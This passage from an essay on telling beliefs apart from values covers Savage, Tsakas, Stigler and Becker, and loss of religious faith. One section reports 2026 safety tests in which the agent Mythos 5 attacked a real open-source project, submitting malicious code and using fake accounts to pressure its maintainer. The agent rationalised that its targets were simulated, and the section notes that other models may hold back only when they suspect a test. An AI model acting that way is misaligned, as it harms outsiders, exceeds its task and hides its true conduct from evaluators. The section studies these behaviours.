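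Let *q* be the probability he gives to her survival. In the extreme case, $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and nothing if she dies. Then

value of betting on her survival = *q* × 1 = *q*

value of betting on the coin = *q* × ½ × 1 + (1 − *q*) × ½ × 0 = *q*/2

The husband should bet on his wife's survival even if he thinks she has one chance in a hundred. He should still do so if the alternative is a bet on a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100, and anyone using Savage's method would then wrongly conclude that he is more than 99% sure she will live.

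Savage's rules do not exclude such people. They require that someone who prefers one prize to another in one state prefer it in every state. A slightly less desperate husband could satisfy this if he would rather have $100 than $50 whether his wife lives or dies, even though he would care much less about the difference if she died.

Savage answered later that month. He suggested describing consequences so that any of them could occur in any state, and said he could imagine the wife dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health. The husband could then tell us how much he would enjoy having $100 and her company in the state where the operation had killed her. That would save the theory, but it would not let us infer his beliefs from his behaviour, because nobody can offer him such a bet and watch what he does. Savage was not really satisfied with this answer. Tsakas (2023),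 in *Belief identification by proxy*, quotes him as calling the problem serious and adding, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Same choices, different minds

Aumann's husband is an instance of a general result, which economists call the identification problem. Write μ(*s*) for the probability that a person gives to state *s*, and *u*(*s*, *x*) for the utility of getting *x* in that state. An act *f* that yields *f*(*s*) in each state has the expected utility

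EU(*f*) = Σ μ(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *f*(*s*)), summed over the states *s*.

Now replace μ with any other probabilities μ′ that rule out none of the states, and rescale the utilities to match:

*u*′(*s*, *x*) = [μ(*s*) / μ′(*s*)] × *u*(*s*, *x*)

Suppose we multiply the probability of a state by five and divide the utility of everything in that state by five. We must then lower the other probabilities so that they all still add up to one, and raise the utilities in those states to compensate. In every state μ′ × *u*′ equals μ × *u*, so every act has the same expected utility as before and the person makes the same choices.

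Tsakas works through a variant of Aumann's story. A woman's husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, and may or may not recover within a year. She can buy insurance for $10,000 that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she finds that she doesn't mind whether she buys it or not. The policy would cost her $10,000 if he recovers and leave her $90,000 better off if he doesn't. Let *m* be how many times more a dollar is worth to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. If the two sides balance for her, then

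P(paralysed) / P(recovers) = *m* / 9

| How many times more a dollar is worth if he recovers (*m*) | Her probability that he stays paralysed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 75% |

Most economists assume that *m* is 1, so they would report that she is 90% confident he will recover. She may in fact think his chances are even. In every row, she would be equally undecided about this policy and would make the same choice about any other policy that paid out on his health.

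Some theorists concluded that the problem doesn't matter, because any row of the table predicts her choices equally well. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that we often want to know people's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house. The difference between belief and value also matters when we want to change someone's mind and must decide whether to argue about the facts.

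### Two people who stop eating crab

A similar calculation applies to someone deciding whether to eat an animal. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the crab's suffering when a cook boils it, *w* the weight she gives to that suffering, and *b* the pleasure of eating it. She avoids crab when

*p* × *w* > *b*

Suppose Ruth and Helen both start with *p* = 0.1, *w* = 10 and *b* = 3, so both eat crab. Ruth then reads the evidence that persuaded the British government to recognise crabs as sentient, and her *p* rises to 0.5. Helen nurses a dying dog and comes to care five times as much about animals' pain, but her *p* stays at 0.1.

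| | *p* | *w* | *p* × *w* | Eats crab if *b* = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both women at first | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | yes |
| Ruth after reading the evidence | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | no |
| Helen after nursing the dog | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | no |

A fishmonger would see two customers stop buying crab. If he offered them better crabs, each would buy only when the pleasure exceeded 5, so he could never learn which of them had changed her values.

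The correction test does not separate the two women either if it removes the belief entirely. If a scientist convinced both that crabs feel nothing, *p* × *w* would be zero for each, and both would eat crab again. Both women abstain because they believe crabs may suffer, although only Ruth began abstaining because that belief changed. To tell them apart, the scientist has to bring both to the same nonzero *p*. If he persuaded them that the chance that crabs suffer is 0.1, Ruth would go back to eating crab and Helen would not.

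Sometimes we can rule out a change in belief as the reason someone's behaviour changed. A carter who beat his horse in 1800 was already nearly certain that it felt pain, so his *p* was close to 1 and could hardly have risen. If he was treating horses better by 1840, he either gave their pain more weight or had less to gain from beating them, perhaps because a magistrate might fine him.

Another way to separate Ruth from Helen is to find a second choice that depends on *p* alone, such as a $100 bet on whether crabs suffer. Aumann's objection has little force here, because $100 is worth about the same to either woman whether or not crabs suffer. But nobody could pay out on the bet, because nobody can settle the question. The women could bet on whether the next study will find that injured crabs seek out painkillers, but they might agree about that and still disagree about whether such a crab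 is in pain. It may be easier to measure *w*, for example by asking how much each would pay to spare a dog some pain, since neither doubts that dogs feel it. Helen should pay more, unless her new concern is only for crabs.

Or we could ask them how likely they think it is that a crab suffers. Economists are right that people can answer carelessly or dishonestly, and a keen meat eater may have convinced himself that the chance is low. But Ruth has little reason to lie, and we would learn more from her answer than from watching her shop at the fishmonger's for a year.

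### Betting on the drug instead of the husband

It is harder to learn the beliefs of the paralysed man's wife from bets, because the value of her winnings depends on the event she is betting on. Tsakas proposes betting on something else. Suppose the husband joins a trial in which he has an even chance of getting a promising drug or a placebo, and his wife doesn't know which he got. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but if he recovers, it makes no difference to her whether he had the drug.

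We can therefore offer her two bets that both pay only if he recovers, one if he had the drug and the other if he had the placebo. Whatever a dollar is worth to her in that happy event, it is worth the same in both bets and cancels out. If she is indifferent between $1 on the drug and $3 on the placebo, she thinks that a recovered husband would have had the drug with a probability of 75%. Similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed might put that probability at one third. Let *r* be her overall probability that he recovers. She knows that he had a 50% chance of the drug, so

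0.75 × *r* + ⅓ × (1 − *r*) = 0.5

which gives *r* = 0.4. The chance that he had the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Since half the patients get the placebo, she must think that his chance of recovering on the placebo is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. That is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial, and we have found it without knowing what money is worth to her.

The method still needs an assumption, but it is easier to accept. The method would fail if the drug had side effects that she minded, or if she thought the drug was useless. In the second case, both sets of bets would give 50% and we could learn nothing from the equation. Where there is no trial, Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted recovery but may be a charlatan, and taking bets on the doctor. We could not use either method for crabs, because we would have to know whether the crab had suffered before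 we could pay anyone.

### A policy of blaming the facts

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed a rule that avoids the need for such ingenuity, which was to treat tastes as stable over time and much the same for everyone, and to explain changes in behaviour by prices, incomes and what people have learned. They thought an economist who says tastes have changed has usually given up explaining, since a change of taste can account for any behaviour.

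One of Stigler and Becker's examples is a person who enjoys classical music more the more she hears. They say that practice has made her a better listener, so an hour of music gives her more of what she always wanted from it, even though she appears to have acquired a new taste. They would presumably look for something that Helen learned while nursing her dog, such as how much pain an animal can be in without showing it.

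This is often good advice. Turiel in effect followed it when he looked for a belief behind the rule about widows and fish. But the algebra makes it too easy to follow. Whenever *w* seems to have risen fivefold, an economist can say that *p* did instead, as long as *p* started at 0.2 or less. If it started higher, as with the carter's horse, he can look for another belief or a change in costs. His success is therefore no evidence that tastes are stable, since someone who resolved to explain everything by changes in taste could also succeed.

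The philosopher Richard Bradley examined the policy in *Becker's Thesis and Three Models of Preference Change* (2009). In the narrowest of his models, every change in a person's preferences follows from new information combined with the beliefs and desires they already had. A wider model also lets their underlying beliefs change, and the widest lets their fundamental desires change too. Bradley argued that new information alone cannot explain every change in preferences.

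Becoming a parent is a good case for the widest model. A man who has always found babies dull may rearrange his life for his own, though he has learned almost nothing about babies that he couldn't have read in a book. Stigler and Becker could reply that he has learned what it is like to have a child. But if what he has learned is just that he now loves his child, they are calling a change in his values information.

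### Why the simplest explanation may not help

The people in Savage's theory never make mistakes in their reasoning. Real people forget things, miscalculate and give in to temptation, so an observer faces another unknown. If a man loses to his daughter at chess, he may have tried to win and played badly, or lost on purpose.

In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them and choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. They divided an explanation of someone's conduct into two parts. The reward function *R* specifies how much the person wants each outcome. The planner *P* represents how the person thinks, including any mistakes, and turns those wants into conduct. The explanation fits if *P* applied to *R* gives π, a list of what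 the person would do in every situation.

Many explanations fit, and three of them are absurd:

- the person plans perfectly, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does in each situation;
- she always does the worst thing by her own lights, and what she wants is the reverse of that;
- she wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.

They are also very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length *K* of the shortest computer program that states it. Since we can work out π from any explanation that fits, no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π:

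*K*(*P*, *R*) ≥ *K*(π) − a small constant

Each absurd explanation needs only a program for π and a few extra lines, so its length is at most *K*(π) plus a small constant. No explanation that fits the behaviour can be much simpler. The sensible explanation of the chess game may well be longer, because it also says which moves were mistakes, and the moves alone do not show that. An observer who relied only on simplicity would have no reason to choose the sensible explanation, and might have reason to reject it.

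Collecting more observations would not help, because π already includes everything the person would ever do. It also includes everything she would say, so asking her what she wants helps only if we assume that her answers are usually sincere and that she knows herself fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer must make assumptions that the observations cannot supply.

Most of us make such assumptions constantly, and they usually work well. If the father groans when his queen disappears, we assume he didn't mean to lose it, because that is how we would feel. Every way of separating Ruth from Helen depends on similar assumptions, such as that each of them bets to win. The theorem is more worrying when we have less reason to expect others to resemble us.

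### Telling an AI agent that its target was real

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. One agent ran on Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI had asked this agent to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the agent turned to a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed and nobody was harmed.

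In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the testers had invented them. Attacking invented people might have been a legitimate part of the exercise, so by the supposition test the model's error looked factual. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not yet sure to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

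AISI could put the same agent back in the same position many times and change only what it had been told, which Brandt could never do with the Hopi elders. On long tasks, a model like Mythos 5 works from a summary of what it has done so far. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator generating the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer. AISI (2026) announced the results in October.

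With about four additions, the model became more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in most runs but still went ahead in 3 out of 25.

If the model had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was invented, the additions should have stopped it. By the correction test, the attack did not rest on that belief, provided that the additions really changed it. The model may not have believed them, just as students who read about Julie and Mark did not always believe what the interviewer told them. Järviniemi and colleagues checked by asking the model, but a model may give one answer to a direct question and rely on a different belief in the middle of a long task. The results also depended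 on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where they said that an attack would do real harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in just three models.

Anthropic met the same difficulty in four earlier incidents, when its models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In July it said that the models had apparently attacked because they believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based solely on the model's statements. In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library of code while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies of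 the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the work that had led up to it, the copies were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

So the model could interpret such evidence correctly, and having a task to finish seems to have biased it. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they listed 15 kinds of plainly bad argument about whether the maintainer was real. Every kind that the models used favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant and inferred that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 argued badly more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the bad arguments. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and it resembles the way some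 meat eaters come to think poorly of pigs.

The model was not necessarily indifferent to the maintainer. It usually obeyed when the summary told it not to attack, so it may have assumed that the testers allowed whatever they had not forbidden, which would be a mistake about permission. This explanation fits another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, fairly well. In one of the earlier incidents, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because Mythos 5 said when asked that its attack was outside the task.

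Indifference can also be a matter of degree. When Anthropic replayed the upload with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 hardly changed what it did, but it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. If an agent gives harm to a real person a weight of 10 and finishing its task a value of 9, it will carry on until it is more than 90% sure that the person is real. An observer who saw only its behaviour below that threshold would think it didn't care at all. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's conduct reckless, which seems the right word for acting on a convenient belief with too little concern about being wrong. In many other runs, the model may never have considered whether it was harming real people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues replayed included any written reasoning about such harm.

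According to Kumari, a separate analysis that Anthropic published in October found that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic as saying that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". The AISI experiments cannot confirm that because they were all hacking exercises.

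Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios in which an agent could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did, so counting attacks alone would make the two look equally safe. But according to their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack would be harmful or outside the task.

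Even Opus 5.5 may have held back because it suspected its behaviour was being tested, not out of concern for the victim. Anthropic's newer models suspected this far more often than Mythos 5 did, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether these models have improved or have only become better at recognising a test. A model that refrains for this reason is like the neighbour who leaves the old woman alone because he expects the police. To separate the explanations, AISI would need a scenario in which the attack is easy and nothing suggests a test. GPT-5.5 should then attack if only the obstacles were stopping it, and so should Opus 5.5 if it held back only because it suspected a test.

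## Losing belief in God: whether the morality should go too

Belief in God can support a person's whole morality, from honesty in business to what she does on a Sunday morning, so someone who loses it has much more to reconsider than someone who gives up a belief about witches or pigs, which supports only a few practices. Pew Research Center's *Religion and views of right and wrong* reports that in 2023–24, 30% of Americans, and half of the highly religious, said people must believe in God to be moral and have good values. These respondents may have been predicting that unbelievers will behave badly, or they may have meant that unbelievers have no good reason to behave well, which could be true even if all unbelievers behaved perfectly.

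### Nietzsche on George Eliot

The English novelist George Eliot gave up Christianity at 22 and stayed strict about morals all her life. The writer F. W. H. Myers recalled that when they walked in a Cambridge garden in 1873, she called God inconceivable and immortality unbelievable, but duty absolute.

Friedrich Nietzsche thought George Eliot had no right to keep Christian morality after she stopped believing in God. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889) he complains that the English have got rid of the Christian God and cling all the more firmly to Christian morality. He argues that Christianity is a system, and that removing belief in God breaks the whole of it. Christians suppose that only God knows what is good and that people cannot know it for themselves. Nietzsche concludes that their morality is a command, which falls if nobody gave it. When the English think they know good and evil by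 intuition, he says, they are feeling the effects of centuries of Christianity and have forgotten where their intuitions came from. He was an atheist himself and wanted people to give up much of this morality.

Nietzsche's last step is about origins, and a value can outlive its origin, as with the man who took up swimming for his back and came to love it. But Nietzsche also raises a problem about trust. A Christian who thinks God gave her a conscience has a reason to rely on it. If she comes to think it came from long training based on a false belief, she needs another reason. This doesn't show that her conscience is wrong, and Nietzsche's own admiration for strength and nobility must also have an origin, which could be questioned in the same way.

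Eliot had given another reason in an 1857 essay on Edward Young, a poet who saw no point in virtue without an afterlife. She answered that she was honest because she knew how it felt to suffer from dishonesty and did not want others to feel it. She added that the police should watch any man whose only motive for decency was fear of judgment in heaven.

Sympathy is a good reason for honesty and kindness, but a weaker reason for thinking that all people matter equally, since most of us feel more for our neighbours than for strangers. A Christian can say that all people matter equally because God made and loves each of them. Aristotle, who did not believe this, thought some people were slaves by nature. Nietzsche is right that an unbeliever needs other arguments for equality, though she may have good ones.

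In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people who use "ought" in its special moral sense speak as if a law bound them, which makes sense only if they believe in a divine lawgiver. Philosophers had kept using the word after they stopped relying on that belief. She compared this to people still calling each other criminals after they had abolished and forgotten criminal law and the courts. She advised philosophers to stop asking whether an act was "morally wrong" and ask whether it was unjust or untruthful, as Aristotle had done.

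Anscombe did not think that murder would then become acceptable. She wrote that she did not want to argue with anyone who considered it an open question whether to have an innocent man executed, because such a person had a corrupt mind. So even if she is right, former believers lose a way of talking but keep their objections to injustice. They may even keep the way of talking, because words often survive the theories behind them. "Atom" once meant something that nobody could cut, and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. Anscombe could answer that physicists can say what an atom is, while philosophers still disagree about what makes a moral "ought" binding.

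### Plato's question

The usual reply to Nietzsche is much older than Christianity. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

If God commands kindness because it is good, then kindness was good before he commanded it and would still be good if he did not exist. If kindness is good only because he commands it, then cruelty would have been good if he had commanded that. Most believers find that conclusion intolerable, so they seem to be left with the view that the goodness of kindness never depended on his command.

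Some believers look for a way between the two. Robert Adams proposed in 1973 that wrong acts are those that a loving God forbids. A loving God would not command cruelty for its own sake, so this removes the worst consequence. But if God's love matters because love is good in itself, then love is still good without him. A believer could insist that God's nature is the standard of goodness, so someone who stops believing in God loses the standard. She would still know that hungry people suffer and that food helps them, and it is hard to see why that should stop mattering to her.

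The reply is therefore strong when applied to kindness, but it gives no support to worship. If there is a God who deserves worship, perhaps people should worship him without being told to, but they cannot owe worship to a God who does not exist.

The sabbath is a mixed case, because the Bible gives two reasons for it. In Exodus, people must rest on the seventh day because God did so after making the world. Deuteronomy says that servants should be able to rest too, and that the Israelites should remember they were once slaves in Egypt. An unbeliever will reject the reason in Exodus but can accept the one in Deuteronomy. That reason supports a weekly day off for people who work, but not the rule that the day must be Saturday or the ban on lighting a fire.

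Losing belief in God may remove the reason for other duties. John Locke argued that because people are God's property, they may not kill themselves. Someone who opposed assisted dying for that reason alone should reconsider when she stops believing in God. Someone who also feared that relatives would pressure the sick still has that reason to oppose it.

### What religious children think

Many religious children seem to make a similar distinction. Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *God's Word, Religious Rules*, asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16, and then 96 Jewish children, about moral rules and about religious rules that had nothing to do with harm or justice. The children thought that the moral rules, unlike the religious ones, applied to people outside their religion and did not depend on God having said anything about them.

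Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, reports some of the figures and criticises the conclusions Nucci later drew from them. Over 90% of the children said acts such as stealing were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. But only 40% of the Mennonite children's justifications, and 75% of the Jewish children's, mentioned that the act was hurtful or unfair. Sam, an 11-year-old Mennonite, kept saying that stealing was wrong because God forbade it, yet he also said it would be wrong if God had never mentioned it.

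The interviewers also asked what would happen if God commanded stealing or murder. Kunzman objects that the question requires children to imagine away their God, who is good by definition. A 17-year-old called Faith, asked whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God, answered, "That changes the whole thing." Kunzman concludes that these children can recognise a wrong without God's help, but that religion still shapes their moral judgements.

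In *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, Reinecke and Solomon (2023) asked 129 American children aged four to nine whether God could change various things. Older children were more confident than younger ones that he could change physical facts, such as that fire is hotter than snow, and controversial moral claims, such as that nobody should tell a small lie to make a friend happy. But children of every age tended to deny that he could make it all right to call someone a mean name.

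None of these questions quite describes a loss of faith. Sam may think that God would hate stealing even if he had never mentioned it, so an interviewer would have to ask Sam whether stealing would be wrong if there were no God. Believers also differ about which rules are moral. Levine and Rottman (2019) found that Mormon and Muslim participants treated their religious norms as moral, while Jewish participants did not, so a Mormon who lost her faith might feel that more of her morality was at risk than a Jew who lost hers would.

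### When the ancestors stop watching

Belief in ancestral spirits is common even among people without a religion. In South Africa, Pew Research Center found that 81% of the religiously unaffiliated believe in the power of these spirits. Suppose a woman believes her ancestors watch over the family and can be happy or sad, and she has learned to justify nearly everything by what pleases them. She leaves food on the graves, looks after her old parents, tells the truth, refuses to sell the family's land and thinks that only sons should inherit it. Then she becomes convinced that the dead feel nothing.

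She could drop every value she had justified in this way. That is reasonable for leaving food on the graves, if she did it only to please the dead. It would be reasonable for the rest too if she had no other reason to hold them, but almost everyone does have other reasons. Her parents will be cold in winter whether or not her grandmother is watching. If that bothers her, she had a second reason to look after them, which she never needed to mention.

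She could also keep all her values without the justification. Nobody needs a further reason for a final value, so if she has come to care about honesty for its own sake, she can go on being honest. The rule about inheritance is different because it keeps the land from her daughters. She used to be able to tell them that their great-grandfather would be miserable if they got it, but now she would have no reason to give them.

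She could also reinterpret "making the ancestors happy" to mean living as they would have wanted. Many people keep a promise to a dead parent without imagining that the parent will know. Ludwig Feuerbach reinterpreted Christianity in a similar way in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), which Eliot translated into English. He argued that God is humanity's picture of its own best qualities, so people should revere love instead of a loving God. Reinterpreting is reasonable when the new version keeps what made the old one worth caring about. It goes wrong when the ancestors keep all their old authority. Making forty living spirits wretched would be a serious reason not to sell the land, but if the ancestors no longer exist and would merely have disliked the sale, she should sell when her child needs an operation.

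Finally, she could keep most of her values and revise them only where the belief had distorted them. She would go on telling the truth and caring for her parents, but let her daughters inherit. This is usually the most sensible course, though she can judge what counts as a distortion only by her other values. A man who had always resented his parents might conclude that his belief in the ancestors had distorted his view of what he owed his parents. Richard Brandt's proposal to keep the desires a person would still have with full information is one attempt at a standard that is harder to manipulate.

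Nietzsche in effect accused Eliot of keeping her values without a justification. Her essay on Young suggests she had looked for one and found it, at least for honesty.

### The boy who expected a cake

A boy walks home from school looking forward to a cake his mother has promised to bake. She has been too busy, and there is no cake. He loses a false belief and is disappointed, but he still likes cake as much as he did that morning, and may even try to bake one.

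One could similarly argue that someone who loses her faith keeps her final values. On this view, she would still love God if he existed, but she has learned that the world contains less of what she values than she thought. Many of her other attitudes will change, such as her view of eating pork or working on Sundays. But if she held those only because she thought God had given instructions, they were instrumental values, and the final value behind them is intact.

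The objection is that many believers think God is what makes other things good, rather than one good thing among others. The cake did not make the boy's dog or his friends worth caring about, so he still cares about them. But a believer who thought her neighbours mattered because God made them matter may lose her reason to think anything matters when she stops believing in him.

A defender of the comparison can reply that someone may hold a value that nothing in the world could satisfy. For example, a robot that cares only about pleasure might discover that nothing in its universe, itself included, can feel any. Every possible future would then be worth zero to the robot, but it would still value pleasure.

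This reply is consistent, but it depends on the robot knowing what pleasure would be. A believer's deepest commitment might be to do whatever is really good, which she takes to be whatever God wills. Her commitment can survive the loss of God, but it no longer guides her actions. The boy can bake another cake because he knows what a cake is, whereas she has to work out what goodness is before she can look for more of it. This is an informal version of the problem of translating an agent's goal into a new picture of the world. It hardly matters whether we say that her value has changed or has lost its content, because she has to do the same work either way.

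Some people go further and say that the believer does not survive the loss of her faith. They argue that her understanding of the world depends on God, so she cannot imagine being an unbeliever, and that the later unbeliever is a new agent whom she would never have accepted as her successor. The devout may well feel this way, but people who lose their faith usually go on loving the same children, and the feeling is weak evidence because religions often encourage their members to think of losing faith as a kind of death.

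The comparison with the cake could easily become true by definition. Whatever a former believer does, someone can say that her deepest values stayed the same and only her beliefs changed, much as Stigler and Becker could say of someone who develops a new taste for music. But taken seriously, the comparison predicts how she would feel and act. The boy is sorry that there is no cake, and he would eat one if his mother brought it in. A former believer with unchanged values should wish that God existed and should go back to worshipping him if she found good evidence that he does.

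In *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, teenagers who had left the Church described mourning their lost beliefs. Other people are relieved to stop believing. The atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. If a woman who used to love God comes to share Nagel's hope, her values have changed as well as her beliefs. But if someone obeyed God only out of fear of hell, we should expect her to be relieved even if her values haven't changed.

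### What former believers keep

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies comparing people who left a religion with people who still have one and people who never had one. The first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. About 21% of them said they used to be religious, according to Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*. In all three places, the formerly religious rated themselves as less helpful to others than religious people did, but more helpful than people who had never been religious did.

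People may describe themselves too favorably, so the second study, of 1,626 people from the same places, also measured their behavior. Participants could give part of their pay to Save the Children. Religious people gave the most, former believers less, and the never religious the least. Participants could also volunteer to spend 5 to 15 minutes answering extra questions. Among those who did, religious people offered more time than either of the other groups.

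Young points out that all the participants had first answered questions about religion, which may have put current and former believers in a charitable mood. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because the participants also answered many other questions.

The third study used yearly surveys of 31,604 New Zealanders. In any given year, someone was much more likely to leave religion and keep volunteering than to leave religion and stop. This is only weak evidence that leaving religion doesn't reduce volunteering, since most people who volunteer one year also volunteer the next. We would need to know whether those who left religion stopped volunteering more often than those who stayed religious.

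Later studies asked Americans directly about their values. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) covers samples of 312 and 957 people, and 2,071 adolescents and young adults who answered in four waves. It examines five "moral foundations", broad concerns that many psychologists use to describe people's moral views. A companion project followed young people for 10 to 11 years and asked about more general values. Two of the researchers summarise both in *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are ‘done’*, published in The Conversation.

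| What people were asked about | Former believers compared with the religious | Former believers compared with the never religious |
|---|---|---|
| Care, loyalty, authority, purity | lower | higher |
| Fairness | about the same | higher |
| Security, conformity, tradition | lower | higher |
| Benevolence | lower | no clear difference |

If former believers kept only the values they still had a reason for, we would expect them to hold on to kindness and fairness and lose any special attachment to authority and tradition. The findings on fairness fit this, but the rest do not fit very well, because years of religion had a more lasting effect on tradition and conformity than on benevolence. Perhaps religion had little to add to benevolence because nearly everyone values it. But the findings on tradition look more like the effect of upbringing than of argument.

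The effect also seems to fade, since the longer people have been out of religion, the more their values resemble those of people who never had one. A good reason does not weaken with time, so this too suggests that the old values persist out of habit, although some people may just take years to work out what their change of mind implies. In *‘Residue effect’*, Gayman (2021) also reports that former believers valued pleasure, achievement and making their own choices more than the never religious did. The researchers suggest that their religion had restricted these freedoms.

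Not every study finds a residue. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026) compared 1,304 American adults on values connected with cooperation, such as loyalty to family and deference to authority, and found no significant differences between current believers, former believers and the never religious. It therefore found no effect of religion that former believers could have kept. Only 20% of the former believers said they had ever been deeply committed, which raises a doubt about the other studies as well. If the people who leave religion were lukewarm to begin with, their values may already have been between those of the devout and the never religious, and leaving may have changed nothing.

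A bigger problem is that these studies sorted people by whether they called themselves religious, and many people leave a religion but still believe in God. Van Tongeren says in the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away* that some American evangelicals dropped the label after the 2016 election. Gayman (2026), in *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans*, reports that 35% of Americans without a religion believe in God and another 28% in some higher power, while only 16% are atheists. Those who believe in God often share religious Americans' opposition to abortion and support for school prayer. They still hold the belief that supported their morality, so it is no surprise that they kept that morality. A better study would compare former members who still believe in God with those who do not.

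### Habit or reason

A value persists for a reason if something the person still believes or cares about supports it, and by habit if nothing does. Van Tongeren offers three explanations of the residue: religion gives people a lasting way of thinking, habits are hard to break, and people who leave often keep the same friends. Some of his friends no longer believe but still pause before a meal, as if waiting for someone to say grace, which is plainly a harmless habit. Fear can also persist by habit. One of the Polish teenagers was terrified by the idea that leaving the Church meant going to hell, though someone so frightened may still have half believed it.

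Former believers still seem to have reasons for most of morality. In Pew Research Center's *How do ‘nones’ think about morality?*, 83% of Americans without a religion said that not wanting to hurt people was very or extremely important to them in deciding between right and wrong, and only 12% said this about religious beliefs. Most religious Americans also said that not hurting people was important. If they meant it, they would still have a reason to be kind if they lost their faith. But the death penalty surveys suggested that people are poor judges of what their attitudes rest on.

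We would learn more from cases where the two explanations predict different behavior. Suppose a woman has left her church but still gives away a tenth of her income. If she learns that her charity wastes the money and switches to a better one, she probably cares about the people the money is meant to help. If she keeps giving to the same charity and has never wondered why she gives exactly a tenth, she is probably keeping up a habit.

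An apparent habit sometimes has a reason that an observer would not guess. When Eliot lost her faith in 1842, she told her father she would no longer go to church with him. He was furious, and they hardly spoke for months. Then she started going again, on the understanding that she could think what she liked during the service. A psychologist counting her visits would have recorded a religious residue, but she went because her father minded so much.

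## Brandt's proposal: keep the desires that survive full information

Eliot had a reason to keep going to church, but people who lose a belief often can't tell which of their values they still have reason to hold. Richard Brandt gave the most detailed rule for deciding in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He thought people should keep the desires they would still have after thoroughly confronting the facts.

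Brandt called this confrontation "cognitive psychotherapy", though it requires no therapist. Sennett describes the procedure in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. The person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may praise or condemn the desire, offer rewards, use their prestige or put the person in an artificially relaxed mood, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence it. He called a desire rational if it would survive the procedure or be created by it, and irrational if it would disappear. Brandt hoped philosophers could then replace "good" with "rationally desired" and discuss what is worth wanting without using any value words.

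Facts obviously affect what people want as a means, but Brandt applied his procedure to things they want for their own sake. He relied on the psychology of learning, which explained many such desires by association. A boy whose grandmother always gives him sweets may come to love the smell of her kitchen. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes three ways in which Brandt thought people unlearn these desires. They can associate the thing with something unpleasant, they can stop associating it with anything pleasant until the attraction fades, or they can remind themselves how it differs from similar things they like. Piper considers the third the most important for Brandt's argument. She also lists his four kinds of mistaken desire:

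- desires that depend on a false belief;
- desires that come from advertising or cultural bias instead of experience, such as an aversion to a low-prestige job that the person would enjoy;
- desires that generalise from an untypical case, as when someone whom a dog once bit avoids all dogs;
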